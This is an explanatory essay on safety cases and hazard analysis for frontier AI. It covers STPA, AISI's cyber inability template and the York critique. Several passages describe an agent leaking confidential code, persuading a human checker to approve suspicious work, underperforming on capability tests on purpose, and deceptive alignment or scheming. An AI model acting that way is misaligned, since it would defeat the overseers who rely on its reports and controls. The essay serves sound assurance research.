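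Anthropic comes closer to conceding the point. It acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. Until then, it suggests, auditors and standards bodies could review the arguments under voluntary schemes. Khlaaf and West go further and want civil society, legislatures and judicial bodies to set the tolerable risk itself, but both proposals take the final decision away from the developer.

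According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators can hold the public debate that Khlaaf and West ask for when they write such laws. They could also turn the companies' private standards into law without much debate, as the critics fear.

### Harm from a model that passes every test

Khlaaf and West have another objection, which would remain even if a parliament set the thresholds. In their view, AI researchers use "safety" to mean that a model has the right goals or lacks dangerous abilities. Safety engineers instead want to know how a system could hurt someone in a particular setting, including when it works as its makers intended.

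They point to aviation, where regulators certify specific aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. Similarly, a model's score on a set of puzzles does not show whether an army can rely on it to select targets or pass on orders.

One of Khlaaf and West's military examples shows the difference. They cite press reports that Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza as part of identifying targets, although such models are known to be less accurate in Arabic. A mistranslation could get the wrong person killed. A model far below every critical capability level, with no hidden goals, could still make this mistake, and a weaker model would probably make it more often. Arguing that a model is safe because it is not very capable therefore does not address this risk, and may favor the more error-prone model.

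The companies do not claim that their frameworks cover this. Google DeepMind limited its framework to severe risks from powerful capabilities and described it as an addition to Google's other safety practices. Anthropic restricts its policy to catastrophic risks and deals with other harms elsewhere. This scope is legitimate as long as nobody uses the result to call a model safe without qualification.

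Khlaaf and West also separate capabilities from hazards too sharply. Google DeepMind chooses its critical levels by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then working out which abilities each would require. This resembles hazard analysis but is narrower, and Khlaaf and West accept that systematic safety thinking can improve capability evaluations. They point out that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear proliferation and computer crime, and treat it as separate from the hazards that safety engineers study. But the FDA includes tampering among the hazards of an infusion pump. If a model could teach an amateur to make a weapon, that ability is part of the hazard, along with the people who have access and the safeguards that might stop them.

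Khlaaf and West also object to replacing methods such as HAZOP with red-teaming. In AI, red-teaming often means prompting a model until it produces something harmful and then adjusting its safeguards. This can reveal weaknesses, but a team that looks only for forbidden answers is unlikely to ask what happens when a permitted answer is wrong. Khlaaf and West would test unusual and extreme inputs against requirements drawn from the intended use.

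### The name on a military document

Khlaaf and West think the charge of revisionism matters most when somebody has to approve a system. Military duty holders know the term "safety case" from established standards. If an AI company gives a duty holder a document with that name, he or she may assume that engineers have analysed the hazards of the proposed use and compared the risk with a recognised threshold, and could then approve a system with only "a veneer of safety".

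This is a warning about what could happen, since Khlaaf and West do not describe an official who was misled in this way, but the circumstances they describe make it plausible. AI companies were entering the defence market. In 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with the software company Palantir, and OpenAI announced one with the weapons maker Anduril. The US Department of Defense had set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate such models. According to Khlaaf and West, the task force concentrated on capabilities instead of starting from established safety practice, and ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation. The US Navy's chief information officer, by contrast, had advised against operational use of commercial models because of their security weaknesses.

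Using the term more strictly would not be enough to protect these officials. The Nimrod safety case qualified as a safety case under the standards of its time, and the project team still signed it without reading the reports. They might even have looked more closely at a document with an unfamiliar name.

The paper's military focus makes the reply that no agreed threshold exists much weaker, because the Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, already defines acceptable risk. A targeting aid has a stated use, identifiable operators and an official who must approve it, so engineers can analyse its hazards in the ordinary way. Khlaaf and West see no reason to exempt it just because it contains a general-purpose model.

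The same focus makes it harder to apply Khlaaf and West's conclusions to a public chatbot. Neither company wrote its framework to get a weapon approved, and Khlaaf and West do not show that either has offered it to a military buyer for that purpose. They argue that the problem will spread, because military and civilian standards influence each other and a low standard in one can become a precedent for the other. They may be right, but they give no example of this happening with AI.

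A defence ministry can write its own safety case for the use it has in mind, as English hospitals are supposed to do for clinical software. It can treat the developer's argument as evidence about one component, and it does not have to wait for the companies to change their vocabulary. The ministry would then have to examine the translation errors itself, and it would know from the start that neither company's framework covered them.

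## Hazard analysis applied to a frontier AI system

Khlaaf and West wanted AI companies to use established methods of hazard analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied one of these methods to an AI system. Mylius wanted to strengthen AI safety cases, and did the work during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Buhl and colleagues had written their proposal.

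Mylius objects to how companies choose which hazards their safety cases address. In the frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had published by early 2025, Mylius found only unstructured ways to identify hazards, such as expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting. These produce a short list of threat models, the routes by which a model could lead to serious harm. The company then tests its model and argues that it could not lead to serious harm by any of the listed routes. If nobody thinks of a route, nobody tests for it, and a reader of the safety case cannot tell that it is missing. Mylius therefore holds that a safety case cannot give high assurance without a systematic hazard analysis.

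The companies may do more than they publish. Mylius worked from public documents, and the study recommends that companies state in their frameworks which method they use.

### STPA at a library

Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Leveson and Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that it covers accidents in which every part works as specified, as well as those in which something breaks. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced false signals as they unfolded. This was normal, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers who examine components one at a time, as in failure modes and effects analysis, can miss this kind of accident.

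An invented example can illustrate the four steps of STPA. A town library uses a coding agent to maintain the website where readers reserve books. The agent writes a change, a programmer reviews and then approves or rejects it, and a publishing program puts approved changes on the live site.

The analysts first decide which losses to prevent. The library chooses two: strangers learning what a reader has borrowed, and readers losing their reservations. It excludes wasted staff time and records that exclusion, as Leveson and Thomas advise.

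The analysts then name the hazards. In STPA a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances, which is narrower than the usual "potential source of harm". The library lists two:

- H1: The site lets one reader see another reader's records.
- H2: The site discards reservations that readers have not cancelled.

Neither hazard mentions the agent. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming a component this early makes other causes easy to overlook. The analysts also have to draw a boundary around the system, which should contain whatever the library has some control over. That includes the agent, the reviewer, the publishing program and the front desk, but not the readers.

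**Control structure.** Next the analysts map who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. They usually draw a diagram, but a table can hold the same content:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Library manager | Sets the reviewer's deadlines | Weekly count of finished changes |
| Reviewer | Gives the agent tasks; approves or rejects changes; closes the site for maintenance | The agent's summary, the changed lines and the test results |
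| Coding agent | Edits the code; runs the tests | Test results; the reviewer's comments |
| Publishing program | Puts approved changes on the live site | Confirmation that the site is running |

Mapping the system can expose a flaw before any further analysis. A reader who sees a stranger's records will complain to the front desk, which is not in the table because it cannot issue commands. The complaint never reaches the reviewer, who could withdraw the change.

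**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts now go through the control actions and ask how each could lead to a hazard. There are four types:

| Type | Example at the library | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The reviewer does not approve a repair while the site is showing readers each other's records. | H1 |
| Given when it does harm | The reviewer approves a change that removes the login check from the records page. | H1 |
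| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The reviewer approves a new reservation form before the database change that it depends on. | H2 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The reviewer closes the site while reservations move to a new database, but reopens it before the move has finished. | H2 |

Duration matters only for ongoing actions, such as closing the site. An approval is instantaneous, so the analysts would mark that cell "not applicable".

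At this point analysts do not ask whether an entry is likely or whether a safeguard would catch it. JASA (2025), a Japanese association for the embedded systems industry, advises leaving the question of how an unsafe action could happen to the next step. An analyst may drop an entry that plainly could never happen, but should record the reason.

The last step is to identify causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. Leveson and Thomas have analysts consider whether the controller could break down, follow a bad rule, receive a bad instruction or hold a false belief about the system. At the library, a competent reviewer might approve a change that removes the login check because they believe it only tidies the page. The agent's summary describes it that way, and the screen hides long lists of changed lines. The office rule might be to approve anything that passes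 the tests, even though no test tries to open the page without logging in. Or the manager might have asked the reviewer to clear the queue by five o'clock.

A sound decision can also be carried out incorrectly. Suppose the reviewer approves a harmless change and the agent then revises it to fix a spelling mistake. If the publishing program always uses the latest version, readers get code that nobody has approved.

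Most of these scenarios suggest a remedy. The library can cancel an approval when the agent edits the approved change, add a test that tries to open the records without logging in, and send readers' complaints to the reviewer.

None of the scenarios requires the agent to be bad at programming, so a high score on a coding test would not have ruled them out. But the analysis helps the library choose a better evaluation, such as measuring how often the agent's summaries omit a change to a security check. Mylius thinks STPA could similarly help AI companies decide which abilities to test for, by identifying those a model must lack for a safeguard to work.

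### What the study found

Mylius applied the four steps to a published sketch of a safety case. In the sketch, an AI company does internal research with an agent it does not fully trust and relies on safeguards to stop the agent from leaking confidential code. The study starts from a list of 18 hazards and follows one. It numbers at least 24 control actions, from which Mylius selected four unsafe control actions and worked out a causal scenario for each.

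In one scenario, staff detect an attempted leak but put off shutting the agent down because the company wants the research finished. According to Mylius, they delay because the staff wrongly believe closer monitoring will be enough, the managers underestimate the damage from a leak, and the security team lacks the authority to overrule them. In another scenario, the agent persuades a human checker to approve work that the checker would otherwise have found suspicious. In a third, a bug in a technical safeguard goes unnoticed because nothing in the system confirms that the safeguard has worked.

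Mylius argues that the safety case would give more assurance if it dealt with these factors explicitly. The organisational factors are the most valuable to include, because a team that thinks mainly about what a model can do is unlikely to ask who has the authority to switch it off. Haddon-Cave also found organisational causes behind the failure of the Nimrod safety case.

The study is weak as a comparison between methods, however. The original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so a second analyst with any method, or none, would probably have found something to add. In a fair test, two teams would analyse the same system for the same number of hours, one by holding workshops and the other by using STPA. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older engineering methods, STPA found all the scenarios that the others did and many more, at lower cost. They are hardly neutral,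 though, and those comparisons were with methods such as HAZOP, not with workshops of AI experts. Mylius claims only that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, and accepts that other systematic methods might do as well.

The study's starting point is a larger problem, because Mylius took the hazards from an existing threat model. The study follows one of them, that the AI agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders. This wording breaks the handbook's rule against naming a component. Under that rule, the hazard would be that sensitive data leaves the company without permission, whoever sends it. An employee who pasted the code into an outside website would cause the same loss, but the hazard as written does not cover that case. The study therefore tests how well STPA finds the causes of a hazard that experts have already chosen. It provides little evidence on whether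 the method would find hazards that the experts had overlooked, which was the original complaint.

Mylius did not have a real company's system to analyse, and recommends that a developer run a trial. One or two people would take a single threat model, interview the staff who know the system, and compare their results with what the company already had. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. Google has tried something similar on the reliability of its online services. Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects there, and that knowing of them earlier would probably have let Google prevent at least four major incidents.

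### Why developers start with catastrophes

Developers have good reason to concentrate on a few threat models, because they chose the ones with the most severe consequences. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of an event that kills 100 million people averages 100 deaths a year, and a society might never recover from such an event. Few companies have enough safety staff to study every way a chatbot could mislead someone, so it makes sense to begin with pandemics and attacks on power grids. Mylius largely agrees, and thinks a company that already knows which hazards worry it most should work on preventing those rather than try to cover everything.

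Severity is a good basis for choosing which losses to study, but not for choosing among the routes to a loss. A pandemic is equally bad whether it starts with a terrorist who tricks a chatbot's filter, an employee who switches the filter off for a customer, or a software update that disables it by accident. A developer can therefore limit the first step of STPA to catastrophic losses and still carry out the other three in full. As Mylius describes it, the analysts would draw the whole control structure but pursue only the unsafe control actions that could lead to the chosen loss.

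The developer would still need experts such as biologists, who know which stage of making a pathogen defeats most amateurs. Nobody could work that out from a diagram of commands and feedback. Mylius therefore treats threat models as an input to STPA and expects the results to correct them. Mylius also argues that the work can be reduced by reusing much of the control structure from one threat model to the next, and that the systematic format makes it easier to give parts of the work to AI models. But the developer would have to check the AI models' work, because a model that drafts both the safeguards and the list of ways they could fail may miss the same problem in both.

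Choosing hazards by severity also leaves out harms that are individually small but frequent. A mistake that kills one person a week causes 52 deaths a year, yet may never come near a catastrophe framework's threshold. The companies say they deal with such harms elsewhere, and a systematic analysis would at least show which document is supposed to cover them.

### Drawing a line around a capable agent

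STPA cannot begin until someone has defined the system. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) argues that defining the system becomes a scientific problem when it is a highly capable AI. Long is a doctoral student among the safety assurance researchers at York, so the doubt comes from the critics' own profession.

According to Long, if engineers draw the system's boundary too tightly, nobody is responsible for some risks, and if they draw it too widely, the designer is responsible for risks outside his or her control. Engineers also usually consider harm from the system's intended use rather than from attackers. Long thinks it is unclear how to apply these methods to advanced AI, or whether they work for it at all, because anyone who tries runs into the unsolved problems of agent foundations.

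Agent foundations is theoretical research on what it means for something to have goals and make decisions. *Embedded Agency as a Lens on LLM Systems* explains that one part of this research, embedded agency, deals with agents that are part of the environment they reason about. Older theory often used an idealised agent that is outside its world and affects it only through a fixed channel. An engineer makes a similar separation when drawing a boundary between a system and its environment.

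The separation works well at the library, where the agent can only edit code and wait for approval. It would work less well for an agent that runs unattended for weeks, rents computers, writes its own tools and gives instructions to other AI systems. The designer clearly has to worry about a copy of the agent on a rented computer, but may not be able to control it. Whether the copy belongs inside the boundary then depends on what the agent does, which the analysis was supposed to determine.

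The operating domain is similarly hard to define. A robotaxi company can list streets, speeds and weather because engineers know these affect driving, but nobody has a comparable list of the conditions that change how a language model behaves. Intended use is also harder to define for an agent that receives a broad goal and chooses the intermediate steps itself, because the people who set the goal may have had no intentions about those steps.

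The method is even harder to apply if the agent might deliberately deceive its reviewer. To cover security, Leveson and Thomas add a question about how an adversary could tamper with commands or feedback. That works well for an outside intruder, but less well if the agent itself might be the adversary, because the agent produces much of the feedback about itself, including the summaries that the reviewer reads.

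Analysts do not need a theory of the agent's goals if they assume that it may take any action its tools permit, and then ask which of those actions would lead to a hazard. This works as long as the tools are limited and the people who supervise the agent can understand what it does. With a sufficiently capable agent, the same assumption makes every safeguard doubtful, and the analysis may support only the conclusion that the company should withhold those tools.

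Long's argument is therefore strongest for systems with more freedom than the library's agent. Even for those systems, a company does not need a theory of intelligence to establish who has the authority to shut the agent down and how quickly they would hear of a problem. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to AI and found that it could reveal sources of harm in both the development and the operation of such systems. They had to allow for opaque systems, uncertain capabilities and complex outputs, but could still carry out the analysis. According to Mylius, however, the case studies were of narrow systems, so they do not settle whether STPA works for the kind of system that concerns Long.

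The argument does not favour the companies' present approach either. A developer who argues that a model cannot cause a catastrophe also has to say what counts as the model, including which tools it can use and whether other models can help it. If nobody can draw that boundary, the inability argument is weakened as much as the hazard analysis.

### Full tables and missing rows

An outsider can check an STPA analysis for gaps, which nobody can do with a workshop. With 24 control actions and four types of unsafe action, there are 96 cells, and each should contain an entry or a reason for leaving it empty. Each entry refers to a hazard, and each hazard to a loss. If the library replaces its publishing program, it can look up the scenarios that involve the old one and see which claims in its safety case need review. Mylius sets out how to build the whole argument this way, with a claim for each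 loss at the top and evidence about each causal scenario at the bottom.

Recording what the analysts excluded is useful for the same reason. The library, for example, excluded wasted staff time. If the reviewer later falls behind and starts approving changes without reading them, someone can find that decision and reverse it. By contrast, when workshop participants don't discuss a subject, readers of the minutes can seldom tell whether they rejected it or never thought of it.

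Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". Any command is either given or not, and a command that is given can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in how long it lasts. This proves that there is no fifth type, but not that the analysts have listed every command. If the library's analysts forget that the agent can also install software from the internet, the table lacks four cells but still looks full. The circumstances that make an action unsafe are also open-ended, so a cell with one entry may be missing others. JASA makes the more cautious claim that filling in the template secures coverage "to some degree".

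Causal scenarios are even harder to check because they have no such template. In his slides *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, John Thomas proposes that analysts start with a few broad scenarios that cover each class of cause, and add detail only where they have not found a solution. A reviewer could then check the broad scenarios for gaps before reading the detailed ones.

STPA does not produce probabilities. Leveson and Thomas designed it to consider the worst case, and they distrust failure rates for software and people. Their examples include an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 100 aircraft each flying ten hours a day would have one such event about every 27 years, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Mylius adds that expert judgement may be the best available guide to severe AI risks,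 because there is little data and some of the events have no precedent.

Someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a list of scenarios does not show which matter most. The library could measure some of them separately. For example, it could slip 200 harmful changes into the reviewer's queue on a test copy of the site and count the approvals. If the reviewer approved six, the failure rate would be 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 6%. To estimate the risk, the library would also need to know how often the agent proposes such changes. The result would cover only one unsafe action, and whoever accepts the remaining risk would still have to judge, without a number, how much the analysts had missed.

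## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber template, and the York critique

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, November 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The researchers tried to turn the capability evaluations that developers were already running into part of a safety case. The template was joint work by the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

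The template makes an inability argument, that the model is too weak to do the harm even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues chose cyberattacks because people understood the risk fairly well. They chose inability because it was the simplest argument and the one developers already mainly relied on.

### From an attacker to a test score

The developer starts by claiming that the model will pose no unacceptable cyber risk if released, then breaks this claim down into risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues work through one in which a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with a few weeks to spare and at most $1,000, wants to find and exploit weaknesses in the computers of, say, a power company. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three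 years of professional experience.

Nobody can test that on a real power company, so the developer uses proxy tasks called "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set tests the ability to find weaknesses and another the ability to exploit them.

The developer then decides how to run the test. Volunteers could attempt the challenges with the model's help, or the model could attempt them itself as an automated agent. The agent needs a separate test because an attacker with some skill could build one that does better than the attacker would by chatting with the model.

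Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts with only a search engine solve an average of 6 out of 40 challenges, apprentices solve 18, and analysts with the model solve 9. The developer argues that because the model did not raise the analysts' average to 18, it would not make them as dangerous to a power company as apprentices are, and therefore adds no unacceptable risk of this kind.

The pass mark is crude because analysts who solved 16 challenges with the model would also pass, even though they would have closed most of the gap. The template also measures the attacker's skill but not how many more attacks a model might make possible, a question Goemans and colleagues leave to further research.

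They also save work by testing only the easiest risk models, reasoning that an AI too weak to help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a hard one. This may not hold for every attacker, because an expert knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, and so might get more out of the same AI than a beginner.

### An evaluation under another name?

Critics suspect that documents like this are capability evaluations with a more reassuring title. AISI partly concedes this. Its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that people implicitly make an inability argument whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe, and that the template makes the argument explicit.

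That is worth doing if it adds claims that someone could show to be false. In the invented example, a test report would state that analysts with the model solved 9 of 40 challenges under certain conditions. To get from there to "no unacceptable cyber risk", the developer has to establish six more things:

| What the argument must add | Support that the template suggests | A doubt that could defeat it |
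|---|---|---|
| The risk models cover the attacks that matter. | Outside experts check the list. | Governments keep some attack methods secret. |
| A model that fails the challenges would also fail to help with a real attack. | Experiments and expert opinion | Evaluators may choose tasks that the model does badly. |
| The pass mark separates harmless help from dangerous help. | Scores of real people without the model | Volunteers may have different motives from criminals. |
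| The test brought out everything the model can do. | The best known prompts and tools, extra training on the tasks, independent review | A hostile state may have better training data. |
| The model did not fail on purpose. | Extra training; the trend across earlier models | The extra training may not reveal a hidden ability. |
| New kinds of attack will not make the claim false after release. | Monitoring, and plans to revise the argument or withdraw the model | Harm may come too fast, or the company may be reluctant to act. |

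A completed template would therefore contain much more than an evaluation report, and would give a reviewer more to challenge. For example, Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, and see no need for evidence that these cover every attack, because the two are opposites. But they define conventional attacks as well understood and currently observed, and novel ones as future attacks by unknown methods. An attack that researchers have demonstrated but no criminal has used fits neither definition, and a reviewer could not have found this gap from test scores alone.

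Goemans and colleagues say that their template, even when completed, would be only part of a safety case. They suggest that a developer could use STPA to check whether it has identified every major kind of risk, but they do not carry out a hazard analysis. They leave each developer to describe the operating context, including whether people can download the model or only use it through the company's servers. They recommend independent review of the tests, but nobody in the template signs off on the residual risk. AISI says a full safety case would also have to argue that the company has a good safety culture and properly trained staff.

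The charge of relabelling is therefore unfair to the template, though it would apply to a company that filled in only the scores in the table and called the result a safety case. The template also suited a particular period, because AISI expected confidence in inability arguments to fall as test scores approached the thresholds. Developers would then have to argue that their safeguards work.

### Four complaints from York

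In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues at the University of York published safety engineers' fullest critique of this work. They list 13 documents as examples of it, including the cyber template, the two 2024 proposals, and the frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They credit the research with rigorous evaluation methods but think it departs too far from the engineering practice it cites.

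The template includes the claim that the model "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Goemans and colleagues support it with monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline in an emergency. Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. As a point of notation this is debatable, because Adelard's definition of CAE recommends an argument but does not require one. But the objection is right in substance. Monitoring can show that a company would notice an attack and respond, but not that there will be no attack. A hospital would make the same mistake if it cited an alarm as evidence that its oxygen pressure would never fall. If Goemans and colleagues had written out the argument, they would probably have seen that they could support only the weaker claim that the company would contain the harm.

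The broadest complaint from Feakins and colleagues is that safety cases for frontier AI start too late. They say researchers mostly take a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step. The York researchers want AI safety cases to cover earlier decisions too, such as what to remove from the training data and whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read.

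Those decisions matter even to an inability argument. Suppose two models each solve 9 of the 40 challenges, but one developer had removed hacking material from the training data. That developer has a second reason to believe the low score reflects a real lack of ability. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template is for release decisions and that earlier decisions need assurance too. But a company that starts its safety case at release has few good options if the result is bad.

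Feakins and colleagues think this emphasis on release has already misled others. They cite a 2025 paper by Dillon Bowen and co-authors, who took the Ministry of Defence's standard to mean that testing can stop once a developer has one compelling safety case. But the ministry expects the work to continue until the system goes out of service.

The York researchers also criticise Clymer and colleagues for recommending a "risk case" alongside the safety case, because the Ministry of Defence had rejected risk cases, which Haddon-Cave had meant as a replacement for safety cases. This objection is weak, because the ministry's decision not to replace safety cases has little bearing on whether a second team should argue that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues also complain, more fairly, that the proposal lacked detail.

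Feakins and colleagues make a more serious complaint about *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), an AISI paper on how developers could use safety cases. They read it as implying that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for low-capability systems. They think the opposite is more likely, since a powerful system that nobody fully understands needs a well-run company around it.

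The Nimrod's history and the cyber template both support them. Two of the template's defeaters are commercial: a company may choose tests that its model fails, and it may be reluctant to withdraw a model from sale. Neither temptation would weaken as models became more capable and more valuable. AISI had also taken a broader view earlier, in its August 2024 post *Safety cases at AISI*, where it expected safety cases for advanced models to include evidence about the company's internal organisation.

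### Borrowing the name without the methods

Feakins and colleagues' central argument is about why anyone should want safety cases for AI in the first place. In outline, it runs:

1. Engineers have used safety cases in industries where failures can kill people.
2. Those industries have useful methods that developers could transfer to frontier AI.
3. Developers should therefore use safety cases for frontier AI.
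4. If developers transfer none of the relevant methods, step 2 no longer supports step 3.

The reasoning is valid, but the condition in step 4 is not met. Feakins and colleagues themselves find that every work on their list draws on safety-critical methods or literature in some form. Goemans and colleagues, for example, adopted CAE notation and defeaters. The precedent therefore still gives some support, but each method that developers leave out weakens it. The missing methods include hazard analysis, and a poor hazard analysis was one of the main faults in the Nimrod safety case.

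The precedent was never very strong evidence, and Habli and colleagues also accept that industries adopted safety cases without conclusive evidence that they work. Ibrahim Habli also co-wrote the York critique with two others. A developer could drop the appeal to precedent and still want to write down its reasoning so that others can find the mistakes. That is AISI's main reason for the template, and the York argument does not affect it. Feakins and colleagues would reply that a company whose document only presents evidence at release should describe it in different terms.

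### The argument York would put in its place

Feakins and colleagues offer their own sketch, drawn in GSN. In the conference paper's version, the top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated operational context. The two hazardous events under it are output that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while it pursues others.

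For each event, the developer argues that it has sufficient controls during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons, these include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, checking users' identities and monitoring the model's output. Each control is supported by evidence with the numbers left blank, such as an "X%" drop in harmful output compared with earlier models. This structure answers the complaint about timing, because a developer cannot complete it with release tests alone.

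Judged by the four elements, Feakins and colleagues' template is only a modest improvement on the cyber template. Its top goal includes the operating context, but as a blank to fill in. The suggested entries are critical transport infrastructure and public access over the internet, which would need very different arguments. The hazard list consists of the two events and "etc". Feakins and colleagues mark a place where the developer must justify its confidence that the list is complete, but they took both events from existing AI research and did no systematic search.

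The diagram has no place for independent assessment or for a signature. The paper does include an example of a duty holder who accepts a residual risk. A developer cannot remove all weapons-related knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a second kind of safety training. The duty holder accepts that the refusal training may make the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. But sycophancy is a side effect of the control, and the example does not specify how much weapons risk remains or who accepts it.

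The lowest claims in the diagram also rest directly on evidence, a feature Feakins and colleagues criticise in the cyber template. For example, the claim that further training limits dangerous output is supported only by a figure for the reduction. That is harmless, because the claim and the evidence amount to almost the same thing. This suggests that the real fault in the template was that a sweeping claim went far beyond its evidence, with no argument to connect them.

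Filling in the blanks would not settle whether the risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, in which extra training cut a measure of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But a rate of 1% means 10,000 incidents in a million similar situations. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the model could do in each incident, and the phrase "sufficiently controlled" gives no criterion for deciding.

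They turn to ALARP for the most extreme risks. They note that if a release had even a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem infinite. No cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk, so under ALARP the developer would have to take every possible precaution, including not releasing the model. To avoid that conclusion, someone has to put a finite value on the harm or set a separate limit on its probability.

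### Is a dangerous capability a hazard?

Safety engineers disagree about how to describe what a model can do. Feakins and colleagues treat dangerous capabilities as hazardous events, and think AI researchers mean much the same thing by a "threat model". They also see Google DeepMind's critical capability levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which tie stricter safeguards to more capable models, as possible analogues of safety integrity levels. Khlaaf and West object to both ideas. They look for hazards in how people use a system, and think the companies' frameworks lack the kind of risk threshold that integrity levels provide.

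On the first point, Khlaaf and West have the better argument about terminology. A hazardous event is something that happens, whereas a model's knowledge of pathogens is closer to a hazard. The event occurs when the model gives a dangerous answer to somebody who can use it. The York diagram is more precise here than the text around it, since it lists weapons-related "output". But a capability can be a hazard before anyone knows who will use it. An engineer at a chemical plant would put a tank of toxic gas in the hazard log before working out who might be exposed to it.

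The comparison between AI levels and integrity levels is also loose. Both require more protection against greater danger, but only an integrity level gives engineers a failure rate to test. Feakins and colleagues want industry standards to support AI levels, so they are mostly describing what those levels could become. They also mention that engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels.

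Habli and colleagues had taken a middle position in 2025. They held that a general-purpose model cannot cause harm on its own, because even a biological attack needs a person with the motive and resources to carry it out. But they considered some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, worrying in any setting. They likened these to a common cause failure, such as the power cut that could disable both the hospital's oxygen plant and its alarm. They would have the developer show with high confidence that the model does not exhibit such capabilities, without labelling them safe or unsafe. The safety risk would be assessed once it is known where the model will be used. Capability evaluations would therefore serve as evidence about one source of harm.

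### What the sketches were for

AISI never offered its sketches as finished safety cases. In August 2024 it warned readers not to expect high confidence from them, and said its goal was to map uncertainties, open problems and current techniques. It thought existing models were too weak to pose certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and wanted to learn what arguments later models would need. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how AISI's alignment team breaks a broad safety claim into smaller research problems that people can work on in parallel.

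A summary of the Hilton paper is equally frank. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, state that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. They list problems that remain open:

- how to word the top claim;
- which notation suits frontier AI best;
- how to quantify confidence in an argument;
- how far arguments and test results apply beyond the cases studied;
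- whether tests bring out everything a model can do, and whether future models could underperform on purpose.

Feakins and colleagues do not solve these problems either. They choose GSN and a top claim for their sketch but do not show that other choices would be worse.

The same summary describes a review process that is missing from the York diagram. The writer sends the safety case to a red team, which can reject it and explain why. If the red team approves the case, it goes to a decision-maker, who can also reject it. The red team could come from outside the company. If it did, and the decision-maker were named, the process would provide the independent assessment and accountable sign-off that safety engineers want.

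These replies answer any suggestion that AISI mistook its sketches for full safety cases. They are less convincing about the omissions, because engineers already know how to do some of the missing work. Running a hazard analysis, or finding out who could take a model offline in the middle of the night, requires no breakthrough in machine learning. AISI also invited organisations to start applying templates like its own to real systems, and a company could easily take the template and forget the caveats.

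### The BIG argument

Habli and colleagues had already proposed a way to combine the two kinds of work. Their BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded") is a GSN pattern that links four arguments:

- The ethical argument is that the benefits and risks are fairly shared, so that no group bears the risk without any benefit.
- The system argument is that the whole system is safe in its setting, and remains safe if conditions move outside that setting.
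- The argument for a model with one purpose follows the AMLAS method.
- The argument for a general-purpose model covers its dangerous capabilities and the controls on them.

One of their examples shows what it means to build safety in during development. A model recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A sudden change of dose can seriously harm a patient, so the researchers checked how often the model recommended a large one. It did so in 756 of 2,160 cases (35%), while clinicians had made large changes in 3%. The researchers retrained the model with a penalty for large changes and extra information about how the dose was changing, and the model's figure fell to 8%.

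An ordinary accuracy test might have missed this problem because it would not have singled out sudden changes. The researchers learned from the hazard analysis what to measure and what to fix. The new rate is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so a hospital would have to decide whether to accept it or have a doctor approve every large change.

For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues redrew Clymer and colleagues' four kinds of argument in GSN. For each capability, the developer argues either that the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk, and it has to define "unacceptable". A completed cyber template would fit into this argument. For example, a water company that wanted to use a model to maintain its pump software could use the developer's cyber argument as one part of its safety case, and add its own analysis of what would happen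 if the model put a mistake into that software.
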